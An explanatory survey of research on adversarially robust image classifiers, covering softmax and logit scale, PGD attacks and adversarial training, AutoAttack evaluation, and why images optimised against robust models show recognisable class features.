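# Recognisable features in adversarially robust image classifiers and the role of logit scale

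## Classifiers, logits and adversarial training

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network that mostly gives the same answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to a picture. With an ordinary classifier, a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers developed robust classifiers as a defence against such changes, then noticed that altering a picture step by step to raise a robust classifier's score for "ship" tends to produce something that people recognise as a ship. The same process usually produces noise with an ordinary classifier. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) called this effect the "human-recognizability phenomenon" in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*. Logit scale, the overall size of the classifier's raw scores, is one factor that might affect it.

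### From scores to probabilities

A classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out one number for each class on a fixed list. These raw scores are the logits, written z_k for class k. They can be positive or negative, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier with three classes might give a photograph the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Softmax divides each by their sum, 64.7, to give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest. Here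 it is 2, which makes cat e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as dog. For a specified target class, the gap is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, so for ship it is 1 − 4 = −3.

Unlike adding a constant to every logit, multiplying every logit by a factor α changes the model's confidence. With α = 2, the confidence in cat rises to 98.0%, and with α = 0.5 it drops to 62.9%, though cat remains the top class in both cases. This factor is called the logit scale. Dividing every logit by a softmax temperature T is the same operation, with α = 1/T. Temperature is best known as a way to correct trained networks, which tend to be overconfident, according to *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023). The usual reference for this correction is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which describes choosing a single T after training without changing the rest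 of the network.

Training needs a single number for how wrong an answer was, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a ship. Training a standard classifier means adjusting the network's weights (its internal parameters) to lower the average loss over unaltered training images.

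### Adversarial examples and how to find them

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define adversarial examples relative to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. An altered image x′ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label, it is still a valid image, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

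The changes that a perturbation budget allows depend on how distance is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255, the usual one for the CIFAR-10 dataset, lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale used to store colour. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an l2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, or all 3,072 to change at once by about 2.3/255 each.

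Both norms are only rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person, and they fail even as rough measures when ε is large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square. No classifier could, or should, still give that square the photograph's original label.

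The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats a short cycle of steps.

The cycle begins with a single backward pass through the network, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value went up a little. This is one kind of input gradient. Differentiating a logit or a probability with respect to the pixels gives a related but different one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. For the cat photograph above, the formula in Croce and Hein gives −0.156 times the gradient of the cat logit, plus 0.114 times that of the dog logit, plus 0.042 times that of the ship logit. Changing the pixels in this direction mostly lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit.

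Next comes the step. Under an l-infinity budget, PGD keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every pixel value by the same small amount η in that direction:

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

Under an l2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient divided by its length. Either way, the step has a fixed size, and the gradient determines only its direction.

The symbol Π stands for projection, which enforces the budget. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, projection returns it to the edge of the permitted range, and if it has left the range of valid colours, projection clips it. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 when they trained on CIFAR-10. Seven such steps could move a pixel value from 100 to 114, but projection limits it to 108.

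PGD is not guaranteed to find the image with the highest loss within the budget, because the loss has many local maxima there. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

### Training against the attack

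Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. With θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies updating at the worst-case images as a way to lower the outer objective. Its assumptions fail here because real networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the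 training loss still fell steadily.

The strength of the inner attack matters a lot. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step instead of PGD, the network became robust to the narrow set of images that step produces but remained vulnerable to PGD. Training with PGD gave a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. With standard training, the same architecture correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered images.

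TRADES, the other training method that recurs in this literature, makes the exchange between those two figures adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective in two. With f(x) for the classifier's output probabilities:

min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

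The first term measures ordinary accuracy on the unaltered image. The second, the consistency term, penalises the network for giving the perturbed image a different output from the original, whatever the correct label. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ; later papers write β. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out the common implementation, in which the consistency term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The inner search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

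Zhang and colleagues varied the weight while training a fairly small network on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| β | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

A toy example in the same paper shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. A line is divided into strips of width ε, labelled alternately 0 and 1. A classifier that learns the strips exactly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can make it misclassify every point by pushing each one into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers 1 is right half the time, with or without an attack. Natural images are surely not arranged this badly, but the loss of accuracy has persisted.

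### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both before and under attack, for a stated norm and ε. For a large network, nobody can check every perturbed image within ε of a test image, so in practice researchers count a correctly labelled image as robust if every attack they ran on it failed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look robust.

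Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive factor. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks changes its label.

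Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack on logit differences. Resistance that disappears when the attacker rescales or replaces the loss is apparent robustness. Very large logits are one cause, because they can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero in computer arithmetic. The network from Mądry and colleagues did far better, falling from 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack, so their conjecture about PGD was nearly right for their own kind of network. TRADES also lost only a modest amount of robust accuracy, though *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work in which some TRADES settings produced misleading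 gradients.

AutoAttack is still the standard test of adversarial robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely regarded as the most reliable evaluation, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from that leaderboard with standard classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 budget reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, where the best standard classifier reaches 99.5%. Robustness has improved greatly since 2017, but robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at that budget, they trail standard networks of the same or a similar architecture by 7.59 points on average.

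### Aiming at a chosen class

PGD as described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. To target a particular class, the attack computes the loss as if that class were the correct label and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it. Helland and VanHoudnos present the two problems side by side, and they differ only in the label and the direction of the steps.

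Targeted optimisation keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. The starting point may be a photograph of something else, a blank image or random noise. With the perturbation budget ε at 8/255, the procedure is an adversarial attack. With a larger budget, or none, it becomes a way to find out what the classifier responds to. Papers on privacy call the unlimited version model inversion, because a recognisable result may reveal something about the training images.

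The idea is older than adversarial training. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a blank image and maximised

z_c(x) − λ‖x‖₂²

where z_c is the logit of the chosen class c and the second term, with its weight λ, discourages extreme pixel values and so does the work of a budget. They chose the logit over the softmax probability on purpose. A probability can rise because the other classes fall. In the cat example, pushing the dog logit from 2 down to 0 lifts the probability of cat from 84.4% to 93.6% while the cat logit stays at 4, and the picture need not have become any more like a cat. When they tried the probability anyway, the results were visually weaker.

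The same paper introduced the saliency map, which is easy to confuse with targeted optimisation because both use input gradients. To make a saliency map, one computes the gradient of one class's logit for a photograph in a single backward pass and displays the size of the derivative at each pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the logit most. A saliency map leaves the photograph unchanged and describes the classifier only for images very close to it, whereas targeted optimisation changes the image in steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and may end up far from where it began. Because the map shows only sizes, it does not indicate whether a pixel would have to become brighter or darker to raise the logit.

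## What appears when an image is optimised against a robust classifier

Gradient pictures and optimised images both look very different when the classifier is robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared robust and standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Restricted ImageNet. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, into nine broad animal classes such as "dog" and "crab". For each dataset, the team trained one classifier against l-infinity attacks, one against l2 attacks and one in the standard way.

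The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looked like noise for the standard classifiers, but for the robust ones it followed edges and other visible features of the object in the photograph. The gradient was only clipped and rescaled to make it visible.

Next they ran untargeted PGD with much larger budgets than in training. They raised the l2 budget from 1 to 40 for the l2-robust Restricted ImageNet classifier, and from 0.314 to 4.7 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 40 is enough to change all 150,528 values in a colour image of the usual 224 by 224 size by about 26/255 each, which is easy to see. Images optimised against a standard classifier looked like the original photographs with noise on top, while those optimised against a robust one showed features of another class and could often pass for members of that class.

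The evidence for this was a set of example images that the authors judged by eye, without outside viewers or a quality score, and they described the gradient experiments as exploratory. Others had already seen similar effects. Tsipras and colleagues mention a 2015 talk by Ian Goodfellow, who had noticed that targeted attacks on an older type of classifier, the radial basis function network, resembled the target digit even after ordinary training. They also mention Ross and Doshi-Velez, who got similar results on digits and characters without adversarial training, by penalising large input gradients.

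### One classifier, several image tasks

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the observation into a set of tools. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, against l2 attacks with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on Restricted ImageNet and 3 on ImageNet. Each task then used targeted PGD with the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class y:

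minimise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

The tasks differ mainly in the starting image x₀. To generate a new picture, they drew x₀ at random from a normal distribution fitted to the training images of the target class, which gives a blurry field of colour. For super-resolution, x₀ was a small image enlarged by repeating its pixels, and a tight budget kept the result close to it. Inpainting, which fills in a missing patch, needs an extra term:

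L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

Here x is the damaged image, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes to the undamaged part.

| Task | Dataset | l2 budget | Steps | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a photograph's class | Restricted ImageNet | 300 | 500 of size 1 | None |
| Generation | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 60 of size 0.5 | Inception Score 7.5 |
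| Generation | ImageNet | 40 | 60 of size 1 | Inception Score 259.0, FID 36.0 |
| Inpainting, 60-by-60 patch | Restricted ImageNet | 21 | 720 of size 0.1 | None |
| Super-resolution, 7 times | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 50 of size 1 | None |
| Super-resolution, 8 times | Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 40 of size 1 | PSNR 21.53 |

The paper's appendix swaps the step counts and step sizes for inpainting and super-resolution. It lists 0.1 as a number of steps and 720 as the corresponding step size, but the number of steps must be a whole number.

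The two scores for generation give conflicting results on ImageNet. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier's predictions are confident for each generated image and varied across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images inside such a classifier, and lower is better. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's Inception Score of 259.0 beat the 233.1 of BigGAN, then the leading image generator, though the two produced images of slightly different sizes. Its FID was far worse, 36.0 against 7.4. On CIFAR-10, even its Inception Score was below BigGAN's 9.22. Santurkar and colleagues give a good reason to distrust the high ImageNet score. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, and adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, including the one that computes the score.

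The first reviewer on the NeurIPS review page for *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) liked the work but had similar doubts about realism. The reviewer wrote that a number of the generated images were very noisy and that some looked like blends of several pictures.

Super-resolution with the robust classifier was slightly more accurate than bicubic interpolation, an ordinary enlargement formula. It scored 21.53 on peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel-by-pixel accuracy, while bicubic interpolation scored 21.30. That is roughly 5% less squared error. Inpainting sometimes filled the missing region with something plausible that differed from the original, and sometimes with something plainly wrong.

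Changing a photograph of one animal into another is stronger evidence than generating an image from a random start, because the random starting image already has the typical colours and rough layout of the class. The l2 limit of 300 did little to keep the changed photographs meaningful, since it lets all 150,528 values move by more than three quarters of their range. That is enough to turn a photograph into a plain grey square or heavy noise. PGD on the robust classifier still produced images that resembled the target class.

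### Matching a photograph instead of raising a score

In a companion paper, the same group at MIT got recognisable images without raising a class score at all. A ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called its representation R(x), and the last layer computes the logits from that list. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, then altered the source until its representation matched the target's:

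minimise over δ ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

The experiment used Restricted ImageNet and ImageNet, with both standard networks and networks trained against l2 attacks with ε = 3. The search took 10,000 steps of size 1. Its l2 budget of 1,000 had no effect, because even an all-black and an all-white image are only 388 apart at the image size used.

With the robust network, the altered image came to resemble the target photograph in its main features, even when the search started from random noise. This also worked for photographs from classes missing from the training data. With the standard network, the altered image often still looked like the source, even though its representation closely matched the target's. The standard network classified unaltered Restricted ImageNet photographs more accurately, at 98.01% against 92.39%, so its representation was useful for telling animals apart. Under attack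 at ε = 3, its accuracy was 4.74%, against 81.91% for the robust network.

Engstrom and colleagues measured how far the source image had to move for its representation to get close to the target's, but they did not score image quality. The standard network's representation could get close while the image barely changed, whereas the robust network's required a perturbation budget much larger than the one used in training.

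They also optimised images for 200 steps to raise single entries of the representation. In the robust network, raising one entry added stripes to whatever photograph they started from, and raising another added red limbs. In standard networks, the same procedure produced patterns that people could not interpret, and the usual remedies, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image during optimisation, helped only a little.

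Neither of these objectives includes the logits, so multiplying a finished network's logits by α would not change any of these images. Logit scale might still matter during training, when it can affect which representation the network learns.

### Robustness from added noise

These three papers all used adversarial training and share most of their authors. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether a classifier made robust by another method would behave the same way.

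Their method was randomised smoothing, which wraps an ordinary network f. To classify an image, one adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and averages the resulting probabilities:

f̂(x) = average over n ~ N(0, σ²I) of f(x + n)

Two nearby images have almost the same cloud of noisy copies around them, so the averaged output cannot change abruptly from one to the other. This yields a guarantee, which adversarial training does not. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest averaged probabilities, the predicted class stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 length below

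(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. In practice one can only estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with no adversarial examples. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 steps of size 0.7 within an l2 budget of 40 to raise the target class's average logit, averaging each gradient over 20 noisy copies. Features of the target class appeared, much as they did for an adversarially trained network, whereas a standard network gave a grainy version of the original. Minimising the cross-entropy loss also worked, but the images looked less like the target class. Simonyan and colleagues found something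 similar when they compared logits with probabilities. However, the cross-entropy runs also used a different step size and a biased estimate of the gradient, so the loss may not be the only reason for the difference.

With noise of σ = 1, PGD tended to produce a single coherent object, whereas with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object around the image. Larger σ makes the classifier more robust and less accurate, so here more robustness went with better pictures. On CIFAR-10, however, Santurkar and colleagues got almost the same results when they raised the training budget from 0.5 to 1. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small budget to preserve its accuracy. That was enough for image synthesis, although *MAGIC* also used a generative network to narrow the search. A little robustness seems to help a lot, and it is unclear how much more helps.

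The smoothing result makes it much more likely that the effect comes from robustness in general, because a different group found it with a classifier that had not been trained on adversarial examples. But they tested only l2 robustness on one dataset and one architecture, and relied on their own judgement of the images. They also changed two things at once, since the smoothed classifier had both a noise-trained network and gradients averaged over noise, while the standard network at σ = 0 had neither. Averaging alone might clean up an image somewhat, and we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

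### Four things that often go under one name

"Perceptually aligned gradients" became the usual name for these effects, but its meaning varies. Kaur and colleagues meant that repeated gradient steps produce an image resembling the target class. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) applies the name to input gradients that are themselves meaningful to people. A single gradient is different from the outcome of 300 steps, and writers tend to associate two further ideas with them.

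A change is recognisable if people identify it as a feature of the target class without being told the target. The image does not have to be realistic. When Kaur and colleagues generated a "solar dish", the result had several overlapping dishes, which made it easy to recognise but clearly not a photograph. Realism concerns the whole image, and FID is a rough measure of it.

A readable gradient map displays one gradient in which people can make out edges or parts of an object. Like a saliency map, it holds only close to the image it was computed for. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from face recognition, where the attacker tries to reconstruct a person's face from the classifier. The gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth, but an attack with a fixed loss could fail even with useful gradients.

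An explanation of a classifier's decision is a claim about which properties of the image caused it, and that claim can be false. If optimising an image for the "zebra" class produces convincing stripes, then stripes raise the zebra score, but the classifier may still have labelled a particular photograph "zebra" because of the grass.

Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, then altered photographs of zebras to raise the horse score. With l2 training, this gave sensible translations between the two animals. With l-infinity training on the same dataset, it did not produce plausible horses, and the classifier appeared to have associated "horse" with blue sky. Blue sky is recognisable, but it is not a feature of a horse, so the translation failed. The failure revealed more about the classifier than a realistic horse would have, because it pointed to a shortcut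 that the classifier had probably learned from the backgrounds. This interpretation rests on looking at the images. A proper test would be to swap the skies in real photographs and check whether the labels changed.

### CLIP, transformers and larger classifiers

Most of the early work used ResNet-50, which is now old and fairly small. The effect has since appeared in CLIP, a pair of networks trained to convert images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption end up close together. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, but a caption can replace the target class.

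Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made CLIP's image network φ robust by training it further on ImageNet photographs. This was adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, except that the attacker maximised the damage to the embedding:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²

They then started from a grey image and changed its pixels to move its embedding towards that of a chosen photograph. This produced images with the right content from the robust network but noise from the original CLIP. Using a caption as the target also worked, and they could produce images of famous paintings and people that CLIP had memorised. The robust training uses no class labels or softmax, so the effect does not depend on adversarial training with a classification loss.

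Croce and colleagues made robust versions of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They also tested how often the networks' outputs matched human judgements of which of two images is more like a third. For one transformer-based CLIP, the match rate was 85.1% before robust training and 91.1% after. This is a better measurement than any in the 2018 and 2019 papers, but it concerns similarity between existing images, not the quality of optimised ones.

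Training on vast amounts of data has evidently still not been enough to make images optimised against standard models recognisable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) presents images that CLIP matches to the caption "a photo of a bedroom", and they look like noise, as do the images it matches to a string of random letters.

Images made this way still tend to lack realism. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* describes an earlier adversarially trained CLIP, CLIPAG, that can generate images from text by changing pixels directly, but argues that realistic results need more advanced techniques. One solution is to add a second model. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) paired a robust classifier with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many small steps. The diffusion model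 keeps the picture looking natural, and the classifier's gradient steers it towards the chosen class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a guiding classifier adversarially for the same reason, so the 2018 observation is still used in practice.

A harder test of recent robust classifiers gave a much less favourable result. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested two convolutional and two transformer-based classifiers, the largest with nearly 200 million parameters. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that one confidently put in class A and the other in class B. Earlier researchers had tried this on small images by following gradients in pixel space, but when both classifiers were robust, people often could not recognise the results as anything. Reznik and colleagues therefore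 searched the outputs of a generative network without using gradients, which kept the images object-like.

People agreed with one another about these images 81.3% of the time, but each of the four classifiers matched their choices only about half the time. Two classifiers that always give opposite answers must average 50% between them, so this result shows only that none of the four was closer to human judgement than the others. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time.

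These results do not overturn the original observation, because a search for disagreements selects images that at least one robust classifier labels differently from people. They do rule out the stronger claim that any image a robust classifier confidently classifies as a ship will look like a ship. They also leave open whether robust transformers produce changes as recognisable as ResNet-50 does, since Reznik and colleagues never followed a single classifier's gradient through pixel space.

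## Why robust training makes the changes recognisable

Adversarial training lowers a classification loss on perturbed images. That loss does not depend on what people can see, so recognisable features are a side effect. In most explanations, the attack forces the network to stop relying on something, but the explanations differ on what that is.

### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard classifiers rely partly on patterns that really do predict the label but that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is the average of y · f(x). Its robust usefulness is what remains when an attacker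 picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive under attack and non-robust if the attacker can make it negative. Standard training rewards usefulness alone, so a network learns non-robust features as readily as robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues studied this exactly in a task with two classes of normally distributed points. In a tiny version of that task, an image has only two pixel values, which average 1 and 0.2 in class +1, and −1 and −0.2 in class −1. They vary independently around those averages, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second value differs little between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it is the better predictor, with a usefulness of 0.89 against 0.71 for the first. An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can push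 the second value's usefulness down to −1.34, while the first value's falls only to 0.35.

A linear classifier computes w·x for a weight vector w and predicts the class from its sign. If μ is the mean of class +1 and Σ is the covariance matrix, the most accurate weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, which here is (1, 20). The gradient of a linear score is w at every image, so targeted optimisation changes the second pixel value 20 times as fast as the first, but the class means differ five times as much in the first value as in the second. The image therefore moves at 76° to the line between the class means and ends up looking very little like the other class.

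An l2 attacker can lower the classifier's margin, y · (w·x), by ε‖w‖. The weights with the highest accuracy under attack therefore maximise

(w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w ∝ (Σ + κI)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix and κ is a number that starts at 0 when ε = 0 and grows with ε. The formula is the same as before, except that every direction now has an extra variance of κ. That hardly matters for a direction that already varies a lot, but it removes the advantage of a faint, consistent one. As κ grows, w turns towards μ, which points along the difference between the class means. With ε = 0.5, κ is about 0.85 and the weights are proportional to (1, 0.43), only 12° from that line. Accuracy on unaltered images falls from 98.7% to 86.1%, but accuracy under attack rises from about 1% to 70.6%.

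Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that robust training combines the geometry of the data with that of the attacker's budget, and that a standard classifier's gradient can point well away from the direction between the classes. The linear model explains why robust training changes the gradient's direction, but not why recognisable details such as antlers or masts appear. The difference between the average deer and the average ship is a blurry image without such details. A linear classifier also has the same gradient for every image, whereas a network's gradient depends on the image.

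They also ran two experiments on real images. In one, they built a new training set from CIFAR-10 with the representation-matching procedure that Engstrom and colleagues used. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until a robust network's representation of it matched that of the training image, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A fresh network trained on this set in the standard way was accurate on the original test images and fairly robust. When they matched a standard network's representation instead, the fresh network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the fresh network had a different architecture from the first, so the altered images probably did not merely encode the first network's weights.

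In the other experiment, each training image was perturbed slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, and then relabelled as that class. To a person, every label in the resulting training set looks wrong. But a network trained on it still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. The perturbations must therefore contain information that predicts the class, even though they look like noise to people.

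Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that exploits no such features. Their result also does not fully explain why the changes are recognisable. Adversarial training removes patterns that an attacker can reverse within a given l2 or l-infinity budget. These only roughly match the patterns that people cannot see, so a large but meaningless texture could survive training.

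### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Helland and VanHoudnos looked at how steeply the classifier's output changes around each image. Near an image x, a first-order approximation treats the loss as a flat slope:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL

The attacker's best perturbation makes δ·∇ₓL as large as possible, and a single PGD step of size ε does this. It raises the loss by ε times the sum of the derivatives' sizes under an l-infinity budget, and by ε times the gradient's length under an l2 budget. If three pixel values have derivatives of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the rise is 0.8ε in the l-infinity case and 0.55ε in the l2 case. Putting the attacker's best result back into the adversarial training objective gives

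min over θ of the average of [ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖_q ]

where q = 1 for an l-infinity attacker and q = 2 for an l2 attacker. To first order, then, adversarial training is standard training plus a penalty on large input gradients of the loss. The approximation is good only when ε is small enough for the slope to stay nearly constant across the whole budget.

The consistency term in TRADES has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its first-order term vanishes and the leading term is the second-order one, ½δᵀFδ. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of (∇ₓL)(∇ₓL)ᵀ over all labels, weighted by the probabilities the classifier gives them. TRADES therefore penalises the gradients for all labels, not just the correct one as in ordinary adversarial training.

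Both methods therefore have a term that makes the classifier smooth (its output changes slowly as the image changes) and a cross-entropy term that places the boundary between the classes. Helland and VanHoudnos call this placement orientation, and claim that smoothness and orientation together are enough to produce recognisable changes. Orientation points the gradient towards regions where images of the target class are common, and smoothness keeps the steps from getting stuck in a local optimum far from any real image.

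To test this, they trained eight versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for 15 epochs from the same random seed. Two of them, a standard network and one made by defensive distillation, had no adversarial defence in the training itself. In distillation, a new network learns to reproduce an earlier network's probabilities, here with a softmax temperature of 100 for both. A third network used the gradient penalty directly, and a fourth used the Fisher penalty. The fifth used FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which trains against a single gradient step. The last three used seven-step PGD, TRADES with β = 6, and TRADES with β = 10,000. Methods that needed a budget used 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

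They then started from random noise and took 2,048 targeted steps of 2/255 towards each class, without projection. These steps could move a pixel value by 16 times the full colour range if they all went in the same direction.

| Training | What Helland and VanHoudnos saw |
|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly the starting noise; a few classes identifiable once the target was known |
| Distillation, T = 100 | Distinct patterns, more recognisable than the standard network's, but rarely enough to identify the class |
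| Gradient penalty | Parts of objects, such as tyres, a bird's head and tail, antler-like shapes, a mast and water |
| Fisher penalty | Similar parts, scattered around the image |
| FGSM | Recognisable classes, with a striking dog |
| PGD | Recognisable classes, with a striking deer and truck |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Less recognisable than FGSM or PGD |
| TRADES, β = 10,000 | Nothing recognisable |

The last network labelled every image "ship", which is a sensible solution when β is so high. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3 and a consistency term of zero. If a network's average consistency term exceeds 0.00023, that term alone adds more than 2.3 to the loss. A constant output is smooth, but its input gradient is zero, so it gives no direction in which to change the image. This shows that smoothness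 alone is not enough to make the changes recognisable, although that is unsurprising in such an extreme case.

The evidence for the main claim is weaker. Helland and VanHoudnos judged the images themselves, by eye, using one network per method. They measured robust accuracy but neither smoothness nor orientation. They also use "orientation" inconsistently, describing standard training as nothing but orientation in their theory but calling the standard network neither smooth nor oriented in the experiment. TRADES with β = 6, the most robust network in the comparison and by their account the strongest smoother of the three attack-based methods, gave less recognisable images than FGSM or PGD. They suggest that the weight β may need more careful tuning. The experiment gives good evidence that gradient penalties produce some recognisable features without adversarial examples, but smoothness alone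 does not determine the quality of the images.

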